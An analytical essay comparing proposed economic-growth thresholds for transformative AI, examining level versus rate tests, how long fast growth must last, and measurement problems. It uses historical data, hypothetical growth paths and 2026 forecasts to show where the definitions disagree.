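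A more basic problem, shown in the first row, is that ordinary growth would make the world economy ten times larger by the early 22nd century even if AI contributed nothing. In Roodman's data, world output rose eightfold between 1960 and 2016. A threshold based on past output therefore needs a deadline, which makes it equivalent to a threshold for average growth. Growing tenfold within 20 years, for example, requires an average of 12.2% a year. Cotra's corollary about doubling within four years also combines a multiple of output with a deadline.

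### Past output or output without AI

Korinek and colleagues compare US output in each of their scenarios with output in a world without AI, which removes ordinary growth from the result. The extreme scenario's gain is 32% on this basis, or 40% compared with output in mid-2026. They describe the modest scenario's 1.6% gain as ten months of ordinary growth, and by the same measure the extreme scenario's gain equals about 14 years.

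Nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI, so that growth rate has to be estimated. A small error in the estimate hardly matters over four years but becomes important over several decades. If output grows by 6% a year for 50 years, it ends up 4.2 times as large as it would have been with 3% growth, but 6.8 times as large as with 2% growth.

Using past output avoids this guesswork but requires a base year. The choice of year matters little when growth is fast. If output grew by 3% a year over a decade, moving the base year from the start of that decade to the end raises a tenfold threshold by 34%. An economy growing by 30% a year makes up that difference in about 13 months.

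A threshold in dollars also depends on how economists convert currencies. An output of $1 quadrillion is 8.5 times world output in 2025 at market exchange rates, but 4.8 times at purchasing-power parity. At 3% annual growth, the world would reach it in about 72 years on the first measure and 53 on the second.

Changing prices cause more trouble for a level test because it compares distant years. Suppose an economy spends $90 on ordinary goods and $10 on computing. The amount of computing then rises 100-fold, its price falls by 99%, and everything else stays the same. At the old prices, output has risen from $100 to $1,090, almost elevenfold. At the new prices, it has risen from $90.10 to $100, or 11%. Statistical agencies can update the prices every year and multiply the yearly changes together, which gives a rise of about 1.6-fold. Comparing neighbouring years is easier because prices and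 products usually differ less between them.

Entirely new products make the comparison even harder. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that economic theory alone can't settle how full automation would affect GDP growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss industrial expansion in terms of the growth of factories, machines and other physical goods rather than GDP. They point out that an industry can become much more productive and still shrink as a share of GDP, as farming did in the United States.

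### Which one fits the Industrial Revolution

Trammell and Korinek describe the Industrial Revolution as a growth effect that raised world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year. Open Philanthropy's charts instead show levels of human well-being and empowerment. The charts come from Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a project that began as a search for developments that matter most to people's lives. For that purpose, the level of well-being people reached is more relevant than the speed of the change.

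In *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, a reply to Muehlhauser, Freitas-Groff (2017) agreed that living conditions had improved enormously but questioned how sharp the turn was. This is hard to judge from a chart of levels, because on a linear scale even growth at a constant rate looks like a long flat line followed by a sudden rise.

The growth rate also gives an earlier signal. Econlib reports estimates by the economist N. F. R. Crafts of British income per person, in 1970 US dollars:

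| Year | Income per person | Average annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | $400 | – |
| 1800 | $430 | 0.2% |
| 1830 | $500 | 0.5% |
| 1860 | $800 | 1.6% |

By 1830, Britain's income growth rate had more than doubled, but income was only 25% higher than in 1760 and did not double until later. If income had kept growing at the 1830–60 rate, it would have reached ten times its 1760 level in about 1963, long after Britain had clearly industrialised.

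A threshold for world output would be reached even later, because the technology would first have to spread across countries. The Industrial Revolution's effect on living standards is still far from complete after two centuries. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now.

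A threshold for income per person might miss the agricultural revolution, one of the two revolutions in Karnofsky's definition. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guessed that quality of life fell noticeably when people took up farming. Total output still rose because farming supported many more people, so a threshold for total output could cover both the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

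The phrase "at least as large as" the Industrial Revolution seems to refer to the size of the change, which favours a test based on the level of output. On Cotra's figures, growth rose from 0.1% to 1% a year. After two centuries, the higher rate leaves output six times as large as the lower one would have. Compared with continued growth at today's 3%, growth of 30% would produce the same sixfold gain in under eight years, and growth of 20% in under twelve. Growth of 6% would produce it in 62 years, despite being well below a 15% threshold.

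## How long fast growth must last

Most of the thresholds specify how fast the economy must grow but not for how long. Some would count a single year of 30% growth even if output shrank the next year. A persistence requirement prevents this by setting a minimum time that fast growth must last.

### What the definitions require

| Definition | How long fast growth must last | What excludes a recovery from a slump |
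|---|---|---|
| Cotra: ten times current growth | not stated, though the corollary covers four years | AI must cause the growth |
| Davidson: above 30% | not stated | nothing |
| Davidson's appendix: above 30% per person | more than ten years | only the length |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: 30% above the earlier peak | one year | the comparison with the peak |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 15% above the earlier peak | one year | the comparison with the peak |
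| Christiano: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | four years, then one more | nothing |
| Nordhaus: 20% | not stated | nothing |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: three to five times normal TFP growth | "sustained", with no number of years | AI must cause the growth |

In the main text of his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks when the "first year of explosive growth" would come under Roodman's model, and so treats one year as enough. On AXRP, Cotra spoke of doubling the economy every two and a half years, which suggests a series of doublings, but she didn't say how many.

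Nordhaus did not need to specify a duration, because growth in his model never falls back after passing 20%, although real growth can. Brynjolfsson and colleagues require a sustained rise, but "sustained" could mean three years or thirty, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) omits the word when he summarises their definition.

### The rebound of 2021

The pandemic gave the world a year of unusually fast growth with no lasting change behind it. The growth rates here come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and use purchasing-power weights:

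| Year | World growth | Output (2019 = 100) | Output if growth had stayed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 97.3 | 103.0 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 103.8 | 106.1 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 107.8 | 109.3 |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 111.3 | 112.6 |

Growth in 2021 was more than twice the 2019 rate. But it averaged only 1.9% a year over 2020 and 2021, leaving output about 2% lower than it would have been with steady 3% growth. By 2023 growth was close to normal again. A threshold of 6% a year, which follows from Benjamin Jones's preference for percentage points, would have given a false alarm in 2021.

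A small economy can grow by more than 30% in a year just by recovering from a slump. Output in the Maldives fell by 32.9% in 2020 and rose by 37.5% in 2021, which still left it 8% below its 2019 level. Macao's output grew by 75.3% in 2023 but was still 21% lower than in 2019. Both recoveries would meet a plain 30% threshold but not Erdil and Besiroglu's version.

A recovery from a slump is fairly unlikely to meet a 30% threshold for annual growth in world output. Output would have to fall by 23% before a return to its old peak could by itself produce a year of 30% growth, and in 2020 it fell by less than 3%. For a 15% threshold, the fall would have to be 13%. Lower thresholds depend more on some other condition to exclude recoveries. The economists' threshold for TFP growth is among the lowest, and its required duration is the hardest to determine.

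Christiano's test has the weakness of counting recovery from a collapse as growth. If a war halved world output and the economy recovered within four years, the recovery would count as a four-year doubling, and any later takeoff would be slow by definition, however abrupt it was. AI Impacts faced a milder version of this problem with the doubling after 1300, which followed two centuries of decline, and set that doubling aside.

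### Investment booms and revised figures

Companies can also raise growth for a few years by building a lot at once. Hou Xintong (2026), covering the IMF's October forecasts in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, writes that the IMF regards AI investment so far as a boost to demand. It is not yet clear whether the investment will also raise productivity, and investors could cut their spending sharply if they came to expect less from AI. World growth is forecast at 3.1%, far below any of the thresholds, though a much larger investment boom might bring it close to one.

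Excluding investment booms altogether would be a mistake. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, all the growth comes from building AI workers and equipment, so an explosion in output would start as an investment boom. In the first year or two, the only way to tell it apart from an ordinary boom would be to guess whether it would continue.

AI could also cause a large level effect, as in a model Davidson cites where automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. This might qualify as explosive growth under a one-year rule but probably not under a ten-year rule. Either answer is acceptable, but a definition should specify whether such temporary growth counts.

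Statisticians also revise past growth figures. In October 2025 the IMF estimated world growth in 2023 at 3.5%, and six months later it lowered the estimate to 3.3%. A change of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters to a threshold of 30%, but it moves a threshold of ten times the current rate by two percentage points.

Errors in measuring output are likely to be larger when an economy is full of new products. Suppose statisticians underestimate one year's output by 5% and measure the next year's output correctly. True growth of 24% then appears as 30.5%. If they measure growth over eight years, the same error in the first year raises the annual average only from 24% to 24.8%.

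### An eight-year test for countries

Development economists needed a persistence requirement long before anyone proposed one for AI. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, wanted to know what makes a country's growth speed up, so they first had to decide which episodes counted. They used real output per person and set three conditions:

1. Growth averages at least 3.5% a year over eight years.
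2. That is at least 2 percentage points faster than the average over the eight years before.
3. Output at the end is at least as high as it had ever been up to the start.

The first condition excludes countries that went from terrible to mediocre growth. The second excludes countries that were already growing fast, and the third excludes pure recoveries. The eight-year period is meant to exclude short booms. Indonesia in 1967 is a classic case that qualifies, because its growth rose from −0.8% to 5.5% a year.

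Hausmann and colleagues called their cut-offs "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and tried others:

| Change to the test | Accelerations found |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Growth of at least 3% | 90 |
| Growth of at least 4% | 68 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 93 |
| Rise of at least 2.5 points | 67 |
| Five years | 125 |
| Ten years | 37 |

Over the ranges tested, changing the number of years made far more difference than changing the growth rates. Yet writers on transformative AI have mostly chosen a growth rate with some care and left the duration vague.

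Fast growth that lasted eight years did not always continue. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the episodes for roughly another decade. The country kept growing by at least 2% a year in 37 of them, grew more slowly in 16, and saw output per person fall in the other 16. Algeria and Trinidad and Tobago, both oil exporters, each began an acceleration in 1975 that passed the test, but their output per person then fell.

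Whether an episode qualified also depended on the data source. When Hausmann and colleagues repeated the test on World Bank figures, 13 of the 53 episodes they could compare no longer qualified. Britain's 1982 acceleration failed because growth was 3.49%, just below the required 3.5%. The sources disagreed far more about Haiti. One showed growth rising to 12.7% a year after 1990, while the other showed output shrinking by 5% a year. Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the effect of an error in a single year, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between sources about the whole period.

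### Adapting the test to 30% world growth

Most of these conditions would make little difference at a 30% growth threshold. World growth is now about 3%, so reaching 30% means a rise of 27 percentage points, and a separate requirement for a 2-point rise adds nothing. The peak condition is also almost redundant, because eight years of 30% growth make an economy 8.2 times as large. A pure recovery could last that long only if output had first fallen by 88%.

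In a one-year rule, by contrast, the peak condition is essential, and its exact wording matters. If output falls by 20% and then grows by 31%, it ends 5% above its old peak. This rebound would satisfy Hausmann and colleagues' third condition but not Erdil and Besiroglu's stricter rule.

The eight years are the hardest part to carry over. In the original test, eight years at 3.5% raise income per person by 32%. An economy growing by 30% a year does that in under 13 months. (Strictly, eight annual figures span only seven increases, which would make the economy 6.3 times as large at 30%.)

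Whether to shorten the period depends on its purpose. If it is meant to ensure substantial total growth, one year at 30% is about equivalent to the original eight years. If it is meant to outlast recessions, wars and swings in oil prices, there is less reason to shorten it, because a pandemic, for example, doesn't end sooner when the economy is growing faster. For a threshold as high as 30%, two or three years combined with the peak condition seems a reasonable compromise, though that choice would be as arbitrary as eight years.

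### The cost of waiting

One year of growth at 30% equals ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.03, or about 8.9, years at 3%. Each year added to a persistence requirement therefore postpones the verdict by almost nine years' worth of ordinary growth:

| Years required at 30% | Output at the end, as a multiple of the start | Years of 3% growth for the same rise | Fall in output needed for a pure recovery to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
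| 1 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 17.8 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 26.6 | 54% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 44.4 | 73% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 71.0 | 88% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 93% |

A rule that requires five years of fast growth is very unlikely to be met by accident. But by the time the world meets it, the economy has already grown as much as it ordinarily would in 44 years. Under Davidson's ten-year condition, growth counts as explosive only after output has risen at least 14-fold, far too late for a government that wants a warning.

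The delay matters more when growth is accelerating, because output rises further in the meantime. In the hyperbolic model with an exponent of 0.5, output is 8.4 times as large five years after the current growth rate passes 30%, compared with 3.7 times at a constant 30%. Output becomes infinite after 7.6 years, so the model doesn't extend to the end of an eight-year wait.

Publishing the results takes more time. The latest starting year Hausmann and colleagues could test was 1992, and their paper came out in 2005. Using forecasts would shorten the wait, but Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* warns that the IMF revises its forecasts at each release, "sometimes substantially".

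A period of fast growth can be confirmed years after it starts and still be dated to its first year. Hausmann and colleagues dated the start of each acceleration to the year that best fitted the change in trend, though they needed data from the following years to identify it. Forecasters could treat transformative AI in the same way. If growth stayed above 30% from 2035 to 2037, they would know at the end of 2037 that the threshold had been met in 2035. This works well for settling a forecast, but anyone who has to act in 2035 would have only one year's growth to go on and would have to judge from other evidence whether it will last.

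### An average or a minimum every year

A requirement of "30% a year for five years" could mean that growth averages 30%, or that it is at least 30% in each of the five years. Christiano's test and Cotra's corollary both compare output at the start and end of a period, so they test average growth. Davidson's ten-year condition could mean either.

An average can hide almost anything. Four years of 3% growth and one year of 230% growth average 30% a year. Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, in *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, make this complaint about the eight-year test. Using newer data, they found that it picks out two accelerations in Zimbabwe, starting in 1968 and 2008, which were really one or two strong years after a downturn. It finds none in India, one of the fastest-growing economies of recent decades, because growth there never rose by two percentage points over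 eight years. (In the older data, Hausmann and colleagues had found one in India, starting in 1982.)

Gootjes and colleagues count a period as a growth acceleration only if growth stays above a minimum for at least eight years, with no upper limit. They allow a temporary dip if average growth across the dip and the years around it stays above the minimum. Output at the end must also be at least as high as in every year before the start. The 134 accelerations they found lasted 13.4 years on average, so a fixed period of eight years would have cut many of them short.

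One method sets the minimum growth rate separately for each country, halfway between the country's average growth rate and the standard deviation of its growth, which measures how much growth varies from year to year. It would not suit the world economy, whose growth is much steadier than that of most countries. Applied to the IMF's world figures for 2018–25, it gives a minimum of about 2.8%, which ordinary growth exceeds. A rule for transformative AI could borrow the method's treatment of dips but would have to set its own minimum rate.

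Whether a definition requires 30% growth every year or allows for dips can change the result, as in Guyana. After the country began producing oil offshore, its output grew by 43.5% in 2020, 20.1% in 2021, 63.3% in 2022, 33.8% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024, an average of 40% a year. The whole period would fail a strict 30% minimum because of the second year, but it would pass a test that allows for dips, because growth from 2020 to 2022 averaged over 40%.

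Growth then slowed to 19.3% in 2025, and the IMF projects 16.2% for 2026, 19.7% for 2027 and 1.1% for 2031. Growth would still average 31.6% over the eight years from 2020 to 2027, enough to pass an eight-year test based on the average, though only four of those years exceeded 30%. Under a test with a minimum and an allowance for dips, the run ends in 2024, after five years, and fails.

If growth accelerates smoothly, the two rules differ mainly in when the economy meets them. In the hyperbolic model with an exponent of 0.5, average growth over the past five years reaches 30% about 2.3 years before the economy completes five separate years of at least 30%, and world output nearly triples in between.

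## The same growth paths judged by each threshold

Four hypothetical paths for world output show where the proposed thresholds give different results. Each path starts from the level of output at the end of year 0, an ordinary year of 3% growth.

- **Steady 10%:** growth rises to 10% in year 1 and stays there.
- **Two-year burst:** growth is just over 30% in years 1 and 2, then returns to 3%.
- **Acceleration:** the growth rate rises by a quarter of itself every year, to 3.75% in year 1, 4.7% in year 2 and so on.
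- **Late jump:** growth stays at 3% through year 10, then leaps to 150% and stays there.

The table gives the year each path first meets each threshold. Nordhaus meant his 20% threshold for the United States, but the table applies it to the world.

| Rule | Steady 10% | Two-year burst | Acceleration | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output up 15% in a year (Forecasting Research Institute) | never | year 1 | year 8 | year 11 |
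| Growth of 20% (Nordhaus) | never | year 1 | year 9 | year 11 |
| Growth above 30% (explosive growth) | never | year 1 | year 11 | year 11 |
| Growth above 30% per person for more than ten years | never | never | year 21 | year 21 |
| Output doubles within four years (Cotra's corollary) | never | never | year 10 | year 11 |
| Output doubles within one year | never | never | year 16 | year 11 |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling (Christiano) | no verdict | no verdict | slow takeoff | fast takeoff |
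| TFP growth at three to five times normal, because of AI | needs TFP and cause | probably too short | needs TFP and cause | needs TFP and cause |
| AI could cause 20–30% growth if used wherever profitable (Cotra) | unknown | by year 1, if AI was the cause | by year 9, if AI was the cause | by year 11, if AI was the cause |
| Output reaches ten times its starting level | year 25 | year 63 | year 14 | year 13 |

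### Where the number matters

On the accelerating path, growth passes 15% in year 8, 20% in year 9 and 30% in year 11. On the late jump, it passes all three at once. Choosing 15%, 20% or 30% as the growth-rate threshold therefore doesn't change which of the four paths qualify, and it moves the date by at most three years.

The choice of threshold matters more if growth levels off between those rates. In Davidson's model with a fixed supply of land, for example, growth could settle at 18% a year. That economy would meet a 15% threshold but not a 20% one, and it would narrowly miss doubling in four years.

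A much lower threshold would also change the result for steady 10% growth, which fails every rule in the table about the speed of output growth. The 6% threshold that follows from Benjamin Jones's preference for percentage points would include this path from year 1 and the accelerating path from year 4. Steady 10% growth would greatly surprise most economists. In an expert survey that Davidson cites, all the respondents thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Forty years of 10% growth would make the world economy 45 times as large, compared with 3.3 times at 3%.

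### Where the form of the rule matters

After eight years, the economy with steady 10% growth is 2.14 times its starting size, and the one with the two-year burst is 2.02 times, an average of 9.2% a year. Under a 30% threshold, the burst qualifies as transformative in its first year, while the steady growth never qualifies. Any one-year threshold between 10% and 30% gives the same result. The two economies are classified differently because these thresholds measure growth one year at a time.

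The burst leaves output permanently 59% higher than it would have been, equivalent to nearly 16 years of ordinary growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison with the previous peak doesn't exclude the burst, because output never fell, but a rule requiring three years of fast growth would exclude it.

The burst also meets one version of Cotra's threshold but not the other. Its 30% growth is at the top of her range, but output grows only 1.79-fold in four years, short of the doubling her corollary requires. A third year at 30% would be enough to reach it. The corollary therefore adds a modest requirement that fast growth last.

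The thresholds can also disagree because a doubling rule may date the change to either the start or the end of the doubling. On the accelerating path, the first four-year doubling runs from the start of year 7 to the end of year 10. The four-year rule therefore gives a later date than the 20% rule if it uses the end of the doubling, but an earlier date than the 15% rule if it uses the start.

Backdating the change to the start of the earliest four-year doubling puts the late jump three years before growth changes. The jump in year 11 is large enough to double output by itself, so the earliest four-year doubling runs from year 8 to year 11.

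Christiano's rule is the only one in the table that puts the late jump and the accelerating path in different categories. The other rules can distinguish them only by date. On the accelerating path, annual growth reaches 28% in year 10 and 85% in year 15, before output first doubles within a calendar year. On the late jump, output rises by only 34% over the ten years before the change. Christiano uses a ratio of four between the two doubling times, but any whole number from 2 to 23 gives the same verdicts here.

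A jump this large is hard to produce by the route in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, where AI output grows quickly but is at first too small to affect the total. If AI output added one percentage point to world growth in year 10 and brought growth to 150% in year 11, AI output would have to multiply about 150-fold in that year, far faster than the tripling in Christiano's example. Such a jump could happen more easily if governments had kept capable AI out of the economy for years and then allowed it in.

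### What a growth path leaves out

If a change of policy caused the late jump, transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, could have arrived at any time in the ten quiet years, because her condition about profitable use depends on what existing AI could do and the path shows only the growth that happened. For the same reason, steady 10% growth doesn't show that AI doesn't meet her definition.

If something other than AI caused the two-year burst, the growth wouldn't show whether transformative AI existed. The burst would still meet Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, which doesn't depend on the cause.

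The economists' threshold depends on how much of the growth comes from TFP, which the growth paths don't specify. If capital receives 40% of income and the labour force grows by 0.33% a year, sustained output growth of 10% a year requires TFP growth of (1 − 0.4) × (10 − 0.33), or 5.8% a year. That is about 4.5 times an average of 1.3%, so this path would pass if the minimum multiple were three or four and fail if it were five. If AI raised capital's share to 85%, the same output growth would require TFP growth of only about 1.5% a year, which is close to the average, and the path would fail at all three multiples.

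### Where the world stands in December 2026

Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.2%, from 2.9% in September. The OECD expects 3.3% growth in both 2027 and 2028. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%.

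US growth looks faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, and a full year at that pace would give 4.3%. The annual rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Even if 4.3% growth lasted, output would take more than 16 years to double.

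The first official estimate for the third quarter had been 3.4%. Consumer spending and stronger business investment, driven partly by the construction of AI infrastructure, contributed to the increase. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than the 0.2 to 0.6 points that the OECD thinks AI could add to annual productivity growth. A single quarter's growth is therefore too noisy to reveal an effect of that size.

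US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of 3.6% for the quarter alone, also expressed as an annual rate. This figure is higher because productivity grew faster in the third quarter than on average over the whole year. It was published before the government raised its estimate of output, so it may also be revised up.

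If capital grows in line with output, 2.1% growth in output per hour corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.3%, which is ordinary. For TFP growth to triple from an average of 1.3%, output per hour would have to grow by about 6.5% a year once capital had adjusted.

| Rule | Growth required | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five times normal TFP growth | 3.9–6.5%, if the average is 1.3% | about 1.3% (US, estimated) |
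| Forecasting Research Institute | 15% | 3.2% (world, 2026 forecast) |
| Nordhaus | 20% | 2.3% (US, 2026 forecast) |
| Explosive growth | above 30% | 3.2% (world, 2026 forecast) |
| Four-year doubling | 100% over four years | about 14% (world, 2025–28, mostly forecast) |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 3.2% (world, 2026 forecast) |

The world is not close to any of these thresholds. The IMF expects even India, the fastest-growing major economy in its 2026 forecast, to grow by only 7%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The last two rows also show that neither doubling in Christiano's test has happened, so the test has no result yet.

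Present growth could fit either year 0 of the accelerating path or any year before the late jump. Two more years of data would help to distinguish the two paths. If growth rose by a quarter each year from 3.2%, it would reach 4.0% in 2027 and 5.0% in 2028, well above the OECD's forecasts. But if growth stayed near 3%, a later jump would still be possible.

The headline figures don't isolate AI's contribution either. The IMF says the AI boom is offsetting damage from much higher oil and gas prices, so growth without AI would have been slower. Much of that contribution comes from building data centres and selling equipment for them.

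### What slow growth shows about present AI

AI systems now do much advanced research work, yet the world economy is growing at about its usual pace, so no threshold based on measured growth has been met. Cotra's definition depends instead on how fast the economy would grow if people used today's AI everywhere it was profitable.

Current growth very likely understates what existing AI could do. Xinhua reports the OECD's finding that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. Some of that reluctance may be sensible, because a use that looks profitable may not be once a firm counts the cost of retraining staff and checking mistakes.

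The OECD estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI could add up to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would bring world growth to about 4%. Cotra's threshold requires an increase of at least 17 points, nearly thirty times as much. If the estimate is even roughly right, present AI also falls far short of her definition.

The estimate can't answer the question, however, because it is based on current adoption rather than on what would happen if every profitable use became widespread. We could also learn little from it about a system that a company had built but not released.

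Slow growth is better evidence about older AI than about the newest systems. If AI capable of driving 20% growth had been available for the past four years, and people had used it wherever it was profitable, the world economy would have doubled. It has grown far less than that, so either no such AI existed four years ago or people used it far less than they profitably could have. A system completed this year has had no time to raise growth that much. It might even slow growth at first, as businesses spend money on reorganising before they see the benefits.

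AI's success in research also doesn't directly show how much it could raise output. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to gross world product until someone finds a use for it, and a new drug still needs trials and a factory. But if Cotra is right that automating most AI research would make AI transformative, AI could be close to her threshold while growth is still 3%, unless a shortage of computing power holds AI back.
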